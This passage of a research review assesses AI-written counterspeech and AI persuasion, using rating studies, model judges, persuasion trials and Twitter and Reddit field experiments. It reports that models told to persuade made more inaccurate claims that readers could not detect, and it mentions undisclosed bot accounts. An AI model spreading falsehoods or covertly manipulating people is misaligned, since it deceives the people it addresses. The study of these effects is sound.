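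The first group rated replies as more adequate and more likely to persuade the sender when the prompt included the conversation and the sender's past comments than when the plain prompt was used. These replies also scored higher on steering the conversation, but that difference could be due to chance. In the second group, the clearest gain in persuasiveness came from including the conversation without the sender's past comments. Including the conversation therefore probably helps a little, but it is less clear whether the sender's history does. The second group also had to say whether each reply was personalized, which may have revealed what the researchers hoped to find.

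In one exchange, a commenter wrote that they had forgotten about "that idiot". The version with the conversation in its prompt replied that it understood the commenter "may have forgotten about Saskatchewan" and asked them not to insult the people who live there. The reply clearly drew on the thread, but it objected to an insult against Saskatchewan's residents when the commenter had called only one person an idiot.

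Raters found replies dominated by anger the least persuasive and those that conveyed trust or anticipation the most persuasive. Joyful replies also scored rather low, perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place in a quarrel. Older raters tended to give lower scores for persuasiveness.

All of these ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, and none came from the people who sent the original messages. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which tailored replies to real senders backfired.

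The raters also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement averaged 0.004 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any two raters gave a reply the same mark about 29 per cent of the time, and most marks fell in the middle or upper part of the rating scale. With thousands of raters, the average marks can still show that one version is better liked than another, but they are almost no help in predicting which reply would appeal to a particular reader.

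The study included no human-written replies, so it can't show that tailored machine replies are better than a person's. The team also asked readers whether an AI had written the reply, and that suspicion may have influenced their other answers. The model is old, and current models would probably handle a long prompt much better. The team repeated part of the work with Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, but used only automatic scores.

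### Why fine-tuning made the replies worse

Four of the seven rated versions were fine-tuned. Raters thought these sounded more human than the plain-prompt version but were less relevant, adequate, truthful and persuasive. This weakens the case for human-likeness, because a reply can pass for an ordinary Reddit comment by being no more persuasive than one.

The failure was clearest in the version that automatic scores had ranked highest among those using both kinds of information. Cima and colleagues had fine-tuned it on counterspeech and on political discussions from Reddit, and its prompt included the conversation and the sender's past comments. Some 90.6 per cent of its replies neither addressed the sender's conduct nor appealed to a standard of behaviour. When a commenter mocked a campaign slogan with a swear word, the model answered, "I think it's more about the color than anything else."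 By the threshold the team had used to pick the toxic comments, 8.6 per cent of the replies were also toxic, and these could also belong to the first group. In one toxic reply, the model wrote about killing people before they could grow up to vote for the Democrats.

Cima and colleagues tested three explanations and ruled out the first, that the model had too much information to handle. Another version, which received exactly the same information but no fine-tuning, addressed the sender's conduct in some way in all 128 of its replies, while 116 of the fine-tuned version's replies did not.

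The evidence suggests that the model did not pick up bad language from the sender's past comments. Among versions fine-tuned on Reddit discussions, 7.6 per cent of replies were toxic when the prompt included those comments, compared with 9.9 per cent when it did not.

The remaining possible explanation was the training examples. The counterspeech collection consists largely of arguments that rebut a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it. Fine-tuning on that collection alone removed any mention of conduct from 83 per cent of replies. The Reddit discussions taught the model to join in a conversation, but about 19 per cent of them were toxic. Adding these discussions raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent. Replies also got shorter, from about 73 tokens (words or parts of words) without fine-tuning to 17 with it.

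A reply passes the test behind the 90.6 per cent figure if it contains a direct instruction to the sender, an appeal to a norm, or an opening such as "Please stop". The earlier reply about 240 people waiting for language classes would fail, because it only states a fact and draws a conclusion. The test therefore measures whether a reply sounds like a moderator, the role the prompt gave the model. Raters did give lower marks for adequacy to replies that failed, so the test captured something they cared about, but it would also fail some good counterspeech.

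The ratings probably understate the damage from fine-tuning, because the team chose typical replies for people to rate, and none of the 140 crossed the toxicity threshold. Filtering out toxic replies before posting would not fix the fine-tuned versions, since most of the remaining replies would still be small talk. Cima and colleagues conclude that it is safer to put context in the prompt than to train it into the model. That seems sensible for a small model and these training examples, but a larger and cleaner set of replies that addressed the sender might have led to a different result.

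### Automatic scores and model judges

Ratings cost money and expose people to a lot of abuse, so researchers often score replies automatically. The traditional scores measure how similar a machine's reply is to another text, usually a reply that a person wrote. ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that the two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their words by meaning. However, a good reply can look nothing like the one it is compared with.

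Cima and colleagues used text similarity in other ways, measuring a reply's relevance by how many words it shared with the toxic comment. They measured diversity by how much a version's replies differed from each other, and adaptation by how much those replies differed from the plain prompt's.

The automatic rankings differed from the raters' preferences, in one comparison almost reversing them. Two of the three versions that raters liked best were in the experiment only because the automatic scores had put them at the bottom of their category. The seven versions form 21 pairs. For raters who saw only the comment and the reply, the ROUGE-based ranking put the same version ahead as the raters did in 10 pairs, no better than chance (rank correlation -0.05, on a scale from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones). For raters who also saw the context, it matched on 6 pairs (-0.43), and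 a ranking that used BERTScore instead of ROUGE matched on only 3 (-0.71). The two groups of raters agreed with each other on 17 pairs.

The plain prompt produced polite, formulaic paragraphs that raters liked but that scored badly for diversity. The fine-tuned versions produced short, varied remarks. The adaptation measure rewards any difference from the plain prompt's reply, so a remark about the colour of a slogan scores well, and would score just as well if it were nonsense.

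The reversal may be less general than it looks. Three of the seven versions had no fine-tuning and four did, so most of the disagreement could be about whether fine-tuning helped. The team also picked the versions from the extremes of the automatic ranking. Results from seven systems chosen this way can't show that automatic scores would rank any other set backwards, but they are enough to show that nobody should choose a system by such scores alone.

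Many researchers now use a language model to judge replies. Damo and colleagues had one compare replies written with retrieved documents against those in MultiTarget-CONAN, and the best system won 4,976 of 5,003 comparisons. The volunteers also ranked MultiTarget-CONAN last, so the human and model judgments broadly agreed. But Damo and colleagues warn that a model judge may favour the fluent style that models write in.

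Alali and colleagues checked model judges much more closely. They had 12 open models (7 to 141 billion parameters) score the roughly 1,400 human-written replies that the specialists had already scored. The models rated each reply's relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and fitness for use without editing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest agreement with the specialists was 0.19. Four of the models gave nearly every reply the lowest possible score, regardless of quality.

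The better models could rank replies roughly correctly even when their scores were wrong, with rank correlations of up to 0.43. They did somewhat better when they only had to say which of two replies to the same comment was more coherent. The best agreement with the specialists was 0.25 when a model compared the two directly, and 0.35 when the researchers inferred the winner from the model's separate scores for each reply. No model beat random guessing on whether a reply was fit to use when it scored replies one at a time.

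The models agreed with each other far more than with the specialists. When two models from different developers compared pairs of replies for coherence, their agreement with each other reached 0.76, but neither model's agreement with the specialists exceeded 0.21 on the same task. This undermines the common practice of using several model judges and treating their agreement as a sign of reliability, since judges that share a bias will also agree. Damo and colleagues followed this practice in their work on stereotypes, where three small models rated the replies and two of the three were also among the models being tested.

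Models may still be good enough judges for comparing whole systems. Alali and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model ranked systems much as people did, though that is weak evidence that models can judge single replies. They also left out closed models such as GPT-4, which had matched the specialists better than open models did in earlier research on the same collection. The strongest models of late 2026 might match them more closely still. Even a perfect match would leave the question of persuasiveness open, because the specialists scored four other qualities.

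## Persuasion experiments: whether AI changes minds better than people do

In persuasion experiments, researchers ask people for their own opinion before and after showing them an argument, rather than asking raters to guess whether it would persuade somebody else. In text conversations, recent language models were more persuasive than people, even people who argue professionally. Much of their lead seems to come from fitting many facts into long messages, though, and most counterspeech is short.

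### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or a machine, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the table gives each effect as the extra shift compared with that group.

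| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted participants' views by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

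No individual debater or layperson clearly outperformed the AI, although the human side had many advantages. The tournament performers were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

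Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, though this could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace worked better, and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half.

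That result matters for counterspeech because the prompted replies that Cima and colleagues tested were close to the length at which the AI only tied with the debaters. A tie is still impressive, since few counterspeakers are as good as champion debaters. But at this length, a model's main advantage over a skilled person may be that it can write thousands of replies. The contest rules also held the humans back a little by stopping them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, both of which a counterspeaker can do.

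Smaller experiments have found less of a gap between AI and people. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two trials with 811 and 838 Americans. Chatbots reduced polarization about as well as either a fixed text or people with a financial incentive to persuade. Trials of this size could easily miss a difference of a few points.

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The sums are tiny, but the result shows that the AI's lead is not limited to questionnaire answers.

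Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off by September 2026, when the team surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Many claims, and less accurate ones

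Some of the same researchers had already studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible.

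Moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which agrees with the rating study by Cima and colleagues, where the sender's history did not clearly help.

The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how persuasive it was. Across the eight strategies in the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

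These are still correlations. The speed limit changed the length of the messages, the delay between them and the number of claims at once, so it can't show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

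In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after testing its judgments against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

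The falsehoods do not seem to help persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of asking for as many facts as possible, since a model probably runs out of facts it can state accurately and keeps making claims.

Participants in the 2026 experiments could not tell which persuaders made more false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Such errors are riskier for a counterspeaker than for a political campaign, because the person being answered and their friends have good reason to check the reply and can use one invented figure to dismiss the rest. Retrieval is safer because the model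 works only from a vetted document, but that also limits how many facts it can offer, and the council report on language classes supplied only one.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Positions on British policy are very different from hate speech. The experiment closest to hate speech came from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and others have since also used AI to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

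In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on beliefs about Jews. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study and published it in November 2025. The researchers screened 2,432 American adults, of whom 1,224 thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories more likely true than false. The six included claims that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated and that rich Jewish families manipulate world events.

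Each participant explained the belief in their own words, gave their evidence, and rated their confidence in a summary of the belief from 0 to 100. The team then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which was instructed to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding. A control group discussed working from home with the same model. The third group had the same conversation as the control group, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

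The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The warning therefore lowered belief by only about four points more than the control. It is a reasonable proxy for a reply that only denounces a comment. The warning also made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so a wish to please them is unlikely to fully explain the larger drop after the debunking.

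Most participants did not abandon their theory. In the debunking group, average confidence fell from 82 to 67, still well on the believing side of the scale. The conversation worked somewhat less well on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the whole set of antisemitic theories, and on those who liked Jews least.

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 answered a second survey about five weeks later. Average confidence in the debunking group had risen only slightly, to 70. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that the effect had shrunk by about half, mainly because belief in the control group had also declined.

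The results on feelings toward Jews are weaker. Participants rated how favourably they saw Jews before and after, also from 0 to 100, and the debunking made no detectable difference across the whole sample. It did help the 266 people who started out unfavourable, whose ratings rose 7.3 points more than those of similar people in the control group. ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), the press release for the study, included this result in its headline figures as a 25 per cent improvement among initially unfavourable participants. They made up just over a fifth of the sample, but they are the people a counterspeaker would most like to reach.

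It is uncertain whether that improvement lasted. Rabb and colleagues found that people whose feelings had improved more on the day still tended to show more improvement five weeks later, and from this they estimate that about half of the gain persisted. But the difference in feelings between the randomly assigned groups was no longer statistically significant at five weeks. The comparison between groups is safer to rely on, although it included few people.

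Later experiments tested which parts of the method reduce belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 American participants and conspiracy theories of all kinds. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. Removing the evidence weakened the effect. A model instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual conversation. Its replies still described the theory as false, and they contained more stories and more requests to consider how the belief affects others.

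Facts worked better than empathy in the conspiracy experiments, although only empathy had a consistent effect in the Twitter experiment by Hangartner and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the Twitter experiment counted deleted tweets, and people may delete a tweet while still believing it. The conspiracy experiments measured belief in factual claims. Evidence can contradict a claim such as "Immigrants never bother to learn the language", but many hateful comments, such as slurs, make no factual claim.

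### Prejudice towards other groups

Experiments that targeted prejudice directly have produced smaller and less certain results. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to go straight to the final questions. A questionnaire identified the moral values each person held most strongly, and the model framed its case to match. Someone who cared about fairness, for instance, might hear about unequal treatment at work.

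After about six exchanges, participants felt four to five points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, after adjustment for dropout, the difference was under two points and no longer statistically significant. The comparison group had no conversation, so the study can't separate the effect of the argument from that of a friendly chat. In the conversation group, 12.2 per cent quit before the end, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others. Crabtree and colleagues attributed this partly to the longer task and found similar immediate results after several kinds of adjustment.

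Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a better comparison in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to an AI conversation in the style of deep canvassing or to a conversation with the same structure about smartphones. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations immediately afterwards, and support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.14. Both effects are small; the debunking conversation about antisemitic theories reduced belief by 0.64 standard deviations.

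In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 white Americans talk with GPT-4o for five rounds. In three conditions, the model presented immigrants from Latin America as fellow Americans, as both American and Latin American, or as a separate group. A control group talked about technology. Participants in the two conditions that stressed a shared American identity were less inclined than the control group to see immigrants as a separate group, and said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on what participants did to help, or on how much they valued diversity.

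The contrast between these studies and the conspiracy dialogues suggests that a specific false belief is easier to change than a general feeling about a group. The two can be connected, since feelings toward Jews did improve among people who had started out unfavourable. In a related result from party politics, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that people felt warmer towards the other party's supporters after talking with a chatbot that stood in for them. A model scored all 4,012 conversations. It rated this chatbot no friendlier than one that talked about cats and dogs, and slightly less empathic in one experiment, but found that it gave people more information that contradicted their stereotypes. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

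### One reply to one post

All of these experiments used conversations, but counterspeech is often a single reply. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, came closer to that format. In the summer of 2023, they asked 3,340 party supporters in the United States and Britain to state and justify a position on the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument in real time, as another social media user might, and the participants replied.

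The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, was respectful or disrespectful, showed willingness to compromise, and came from a supporter of the participant's own party, a supporter of the other party or someone who named no party. They rated an answer as high quality if it was respectful, contained no partisan attack, and either gave a proper reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise.

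Respect raised the chance of a high-quality answer by nine percentage points, evidence by six, willingness to compromise by five, and not naming a party by four or five. The researchers' statistical model predicts a high-quality answer 47 per cent of the time when all four are present and 24 per cent when none are. Among the roughly 300 people who received one of those two versions, the observed rates were 47 and 29 per cent.

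The experiment compared good AI replies with deliberately bad ones. It had no human replies and no group that went without a reply, so it doesn't show that getting an AI reply doubles the rate of constructive answers. The results can guide how to write a reply, but not whether a machine should write it. Evidence and willingness to compromise helped about as much when the reply was also disrespectful.

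None of the four features changed participants' positions or how certain they were. Evidence and respect did make participants say they were more open to other views. But when offered a link to read more about the issue, half of them clicked it, regardless of the kind of reply they had received.

That null result shows that a good reply changed minds no more than a bad one. It does not show that counterarguments never change minds, because every participant received one. Hruschka and Appel (2026) included a comparison group that received none. They had 1,035 American adults chat with a bot, and those who heard counterarguments on subjects such as gun regulation ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about something non-political. The participants studied by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues had also picked the issue they cared about most, and people are probably hardest to persuade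 on such issues. Someone who regularly posts about immigrants may be similarly hard to persuade on that subject.

### What carries over to counterspeech

In two studies, a single message kept most of the persuasive effect of a full conversation. In *Just the Facts*, one message written for the participant reduced belief by 11.8 points and a full dialogue by 14.6, while an unrelated chat reduced it by 1.4. After adjusting for differences in starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so the message was about two-thirds as persuasive. But 200 words would be a long reply on most platforms. The single message in *Just the Facts* also answered a believer who had just written out their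 reasons, whereas a hateful comment usually offers only one angry sentence to respond to.

The reliance on self-reported attitudes is a more serious weakness. The donations to Save the Children show that AI persuasion can change behaviour, at least when the behaviour costs a few pence and happens immediately. But in the study by Jeboda and colleagues, people said they were more willing to help immigrants and then did not detectably do more to help them. None of these experiments measured whether anyone deleted a comment or posted less hate.

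None of the teams chose participants because they had posted hate. The antisemitism study comes closest, since its participants held hateful beliefs and a fifth of them disliked Jews, but they had said so privately in a survey. Someone who has said the same thing under their own name, where friends can read it, has to back down in public if they change their mind. The effect was also weaker among the most antisemitic participants, which suggests that results from average believers would overstate the effect on committed ones.

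The most important difference from real counterspeech is probably that the participants had agreed to listen. They signed up for a study, usually for pay, and spent up to 15 minutes on a stranger's arguments. Even the users in an undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit had posted in a forum that exists to invite disagreement. A person who has posted a hateful comment, by contrast, gets a reply they did not ask for from someone who disapproves of them, and can freely ignore it. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, many of the senders who answered repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had replied.

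The other gaps may make an effect smaller, but this one can remove it, since an argument can't persuade someone who doesn't read it. If a message lowers belief by 12 points among people who read it properly, and one sender in ten does, the average drop across all senders is about one point. A better model would barely change that average unless it also got more senders to read the message.

Some evidence suggests that people will listen without much pressure. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. However, they had already chosen to take part, and the model was arguing with them about policy, not telling them off. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey. Rabb and colleagues likewise call engagement the central challenge for their debunking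 chatbot, which they have put online for anyone who wants to argue with it.

Bystanders may resemble the participants in these experiments more than senders do. Someone who opens a long thread out of curiosity has at least chosen to read it, and has no comment of their own to defend.

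## Field experiments on senders: AI replies and AI conversations

Two field experiments have tested AI-written messages on people who had recently posted harmful comments. In one, a language model wrote public replies to hateful tweets. In the other, chatbots held private conversations with Reddit users after moderators removed one of their comments. Neither experiment showed that the AI's messages made people behave better. The first experiment's results only weakly support its reputation for showing that AI counterspeech backfires.

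### AI replies on Twitter

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran their experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024. They searched for tweets containing slurs or words such as "jihad", "zionist" and "parasite", then checked by hand which ones were hateful. They lost 114 accounts, mostly because owners changed their privacy settings or X suspended them, and analysed the remaining 2,664.

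The team randomly assigned the senders to five groups, one of which got no reply. Two groups got one of five generic, prewritten messages that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The last two got a reply that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, had written for their tweet, again with either empathy or a warning. The team prompted the model to consider why the post was harmful, then respond respectfully in 30 to 40 words. All the replies came from accounts with unisex English names, which also posted about sunsets and shared NASA posts to look natural. The senders learned about the study only when it was over.

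Two weeks later, the team checked whether each sender had deleted the tweet and collected up to 100 of the sender's posts from those two weeks. They used a classifier to count the hateful posts and Perspective API to score toxicity, which they compared with the toxicity of posts from the two weeks before the reply.

| Reply | Senders who deleted the tweet | Later hateful posts per sender | Change in toxicity |
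|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Some of these differences existed by chance before anyone got a reply, so Bär and colleagues adjusted for each sender's earlier hateful posts, earlier toxicity, follower count and a few other features. After adjustment, senders who got the generic warning posted on average 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group, a drop of about 11 per cent. No other reply clearly reduced hateful posts, and none of the four detectably raised the deletion rate or lowered toxicity.

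This almost reverses the finding of Hangartner and colleagues that only empathy had a consistent effect. Differences in the messages may partly explain this. Hangartner's replies named the people the tweet had hurt, while the generic empathy messages in the new experiment could have been about anyone. One included the line "Together, we can build a kinder world." But the AI's empathy replies usually named the group, and they did no better.

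Bär and colleagues suggest that senders face fewer repercussions because Twitter has become more hostile since the earlier experiments. That may be true, but it fits badly with their results. If senders had less to fear, warnings should have stopped working before empathy did, yet only a warning worked.

### Whether the AI replies backfired

A reply backfires if people behave worse than they would have without it, so only a comparison with the control group can show a backfire. Much of the evidence behind the paper's title instead compares AI replies with generic ones, and an AI reply can be less effective than a generic one without making anyone's behavior worse.

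The generic warning reduced senders' hateful posts by about one compared with the control group. Senders who got an AI warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic warning, so they posted roughly as many as the control group. After adjustment, the estimates for all four replies were below the control group's level, but only the estimate for the generic warning was clearly below it.

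Toxicity follows a similar pattern. It rose 2.8 percentage points more after AI empathy than after generic empathy, but neither group differed detectably from the control group. The measure is also erratic because it is a relative change. Someone whose average score goes from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100 per cent more toxic, even though they are still civil.

Deletion is the only outcome on which an AI reply did detectably worse than no reply. Senders who got AI empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to delete their tweet. Those who got generic empathy were 2.6 points less likely, which was just short of statistical significance, and the two kinds of empathy did not differ significantly from each other. If empathy backfired, it seems to have done so about equally whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

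This result depends on a small number of senders. If the five groups were about the same size, some 38 senders in the control group deleted their tweet, compared with about 20 in the AI empathy group. Both kinds of empathy were compared with the same control group, so an unusually high number of deletions there would make both look harmful. That may have happened, since only 5.1 per cent of senders who got no reply deleted their tweet in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues.

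The number of tests is another reason for caution. Comparing four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and comparing AI with generic replies for each strategy takes another six. Even if no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 would probably look statistically significant. Four did, including the benefit of the generic warning. That is more than chance usually produces, but the tests overlap, since the generic warning group is in two of the four. None of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests, because the lowest p-value was 0.022 and the correction would require one below about 0.003.

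Bär and colleagues looked separately at Twitter's paying subscribers, whose posts the platform promotes. Subscribers responded worse than other senders to AI empathy, with more hateful posts and higher toxicity, and their toxicity was also higher after generic empathy. Empathy might really have backfired in this group, but the analysis added many tests to the original 18, so the result could also be due to chance. In the same analysis, the difference in hateful posts between AI and generic warnings was no longer significant.

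Others often drop these distinctions when they describe the study. Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, an overview of AI for people who work against violent extremism, reports that the AI replies were "associated with an increase in hate posts" without saying what the increase is relative to, so a reader would assume that hate rose compared with sending nothing. On the raw figures, senders posted 0.09 more hateful posts than the control group after an AI warning and 0.89 fewer after AI empathy.

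The paper has not changed since November 2024. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, with which the researchers are affiliated, still listed it as a preprint in August 2026.

### What the comparison with generic replies can't separate

The AI replies differed from the generic ones in at least two ways: a machine wrote them, and each addressed a particular tweet. The experiment had no tailored replies by people and no generic replies by a machine. So if the AI's warnings really were worse, the cause could be the machine's writing, the tailoring or both.

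The warnings also differed in content. The generic ones mostly appealed to self-interest, as in "The internet has a long memory". The AI was told to explain why the post was harmful before giving the warning, so its replies began with a reprimand. When one sender used a slur for Jewish people in a complaint about the rapper Drake's music, the AI said that such words were harmful and promoted antisemitism before mentioning the sender's reputation. Starting with a reprimand could easily annoy a sender who might have accepted a hint about future employers.

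Some of the AI's warnings were also hard to take seriously. It answered a tweet calling the investor Bill Ackman a parasite by warning of "potential legal repercussions", which are very unlikely for such an insult. The sample also included attacks on individuals that many people would call toxic rather than hateful, such as that tweet and another, in capitals, calling Joe Biden a Nazi.

Bär and colleagues offer a different explanation, that senders may have recognised the replies as machine-written and felt deceived. This is plausible, since the research assistants in Song and colleagues' study correctly identified well over 90 per cent of prompted replies. But those assistants were looking for signs of a machine, which the senders had no particular reason to do. Nobody asked the senders whether they suspected anything, so the experiment can't test this explanation.

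The result qualifies the ratings that favour tailored replies. Raters in the study by Cima and colleagues found replies that drew on the conversation somewhat more persuasive than those from a plain prompt. The two results don't strictly conflict, because that study compared different machine replies with each other. But anyone using the ratings to predict what senders would do would have wrongly expected the AI to come out ahead here.

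Bär and colleagues doubt that their experiment was too small to detect a benefit, because it was larger than earlier ones. But they also divided their sample among more groups, leaving about 530 people in each. If a reply raised deletion by 3.6 percentage points, as the perspective replies did in Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, a comparison between two groups of this size would miss the effect nearly half the time. The empathy estimates are negative enough to make a benefit of that size unlikely, but the experiment is less conclusive about warnings.

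### A bot with replies that people wrote

Replies written entirely by people can also misfire. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020. Software looked for personal insults, and a bot answered some of them with one of 35 replies written by the researchers. The replies used seven strategies, such as thanking people for their views while asking for civility, telling them to stop fighting, and posting memes. About 2,700 users got a reply, and about 21,000 were in the control group.

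In the following week, users in the control group, who got no reply, posted an average of 1.14 insults each. The averages for the seven reply strategies were all slightly higher, ranging from 1.17 to 1.28. The replies did not change the chance that a user would post at least one more insult.

Hemphill and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bot caused no clear backlash and can reduce insults. Their case rests on users who insulted people often. Among users who insulted someone again, their model predicts that a bot reply increases insults by about 6 per cent for those who had posted none in the previous month. It predicts a reduction only when more than about 5 per cent of a user's earlier comments were insults. Even among these users, insults did not fall as a share of all comments when the team combined the seven strategies.

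The increase among occasional insulters may be due to errors by the insult detector. The researchers tested it on a set of comments of which about half were insults, and 88 per cent of the comments it flagged were insults. Insults are much rarer on Reddit as a whole, so probably more than 12 per cent of the bot's replies went to people who had insulted nobody. Being told to calm down by a stranger for no reason may have annoyed some of them enough to post insults.

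Unlike the earlier Reddit study by Bilewicz and colleagues, this trial randomly assigned who got a reply. It is therefore better evidence about bots with prewritten replies, and its results are less encouraging. It also shows that a small rise in bad behaviour after a reply is not enough to conclude that AI writing caused it.

### Private conversations on Reddit

A public reply of 40 words gives a language model little chance to do what it does well in laboratory experiments. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots a better chance by using conversations instead. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, including r/aww (cute animals), r/india and r/tifu, where people describe their own blunders. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited 7,393 users to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour online. Moderators had recently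 removed a comment by each of these users, and Perspective API had given it a high toxicity score.

The team openly identified the invitation as coming from a bot designed by university researchers and offered no payment. Of those invited, 893 (12 per cent) agreed. The team then randomly assigned them to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. Early participants talked with GPT-3.5 and later ones with GPT-4.

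In the first of the experiment's two waves, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Depending on the condition, it then told cautionary stories, appealed to the community's norms or used no particular style. Many participants became defensive and found the bot condescending.

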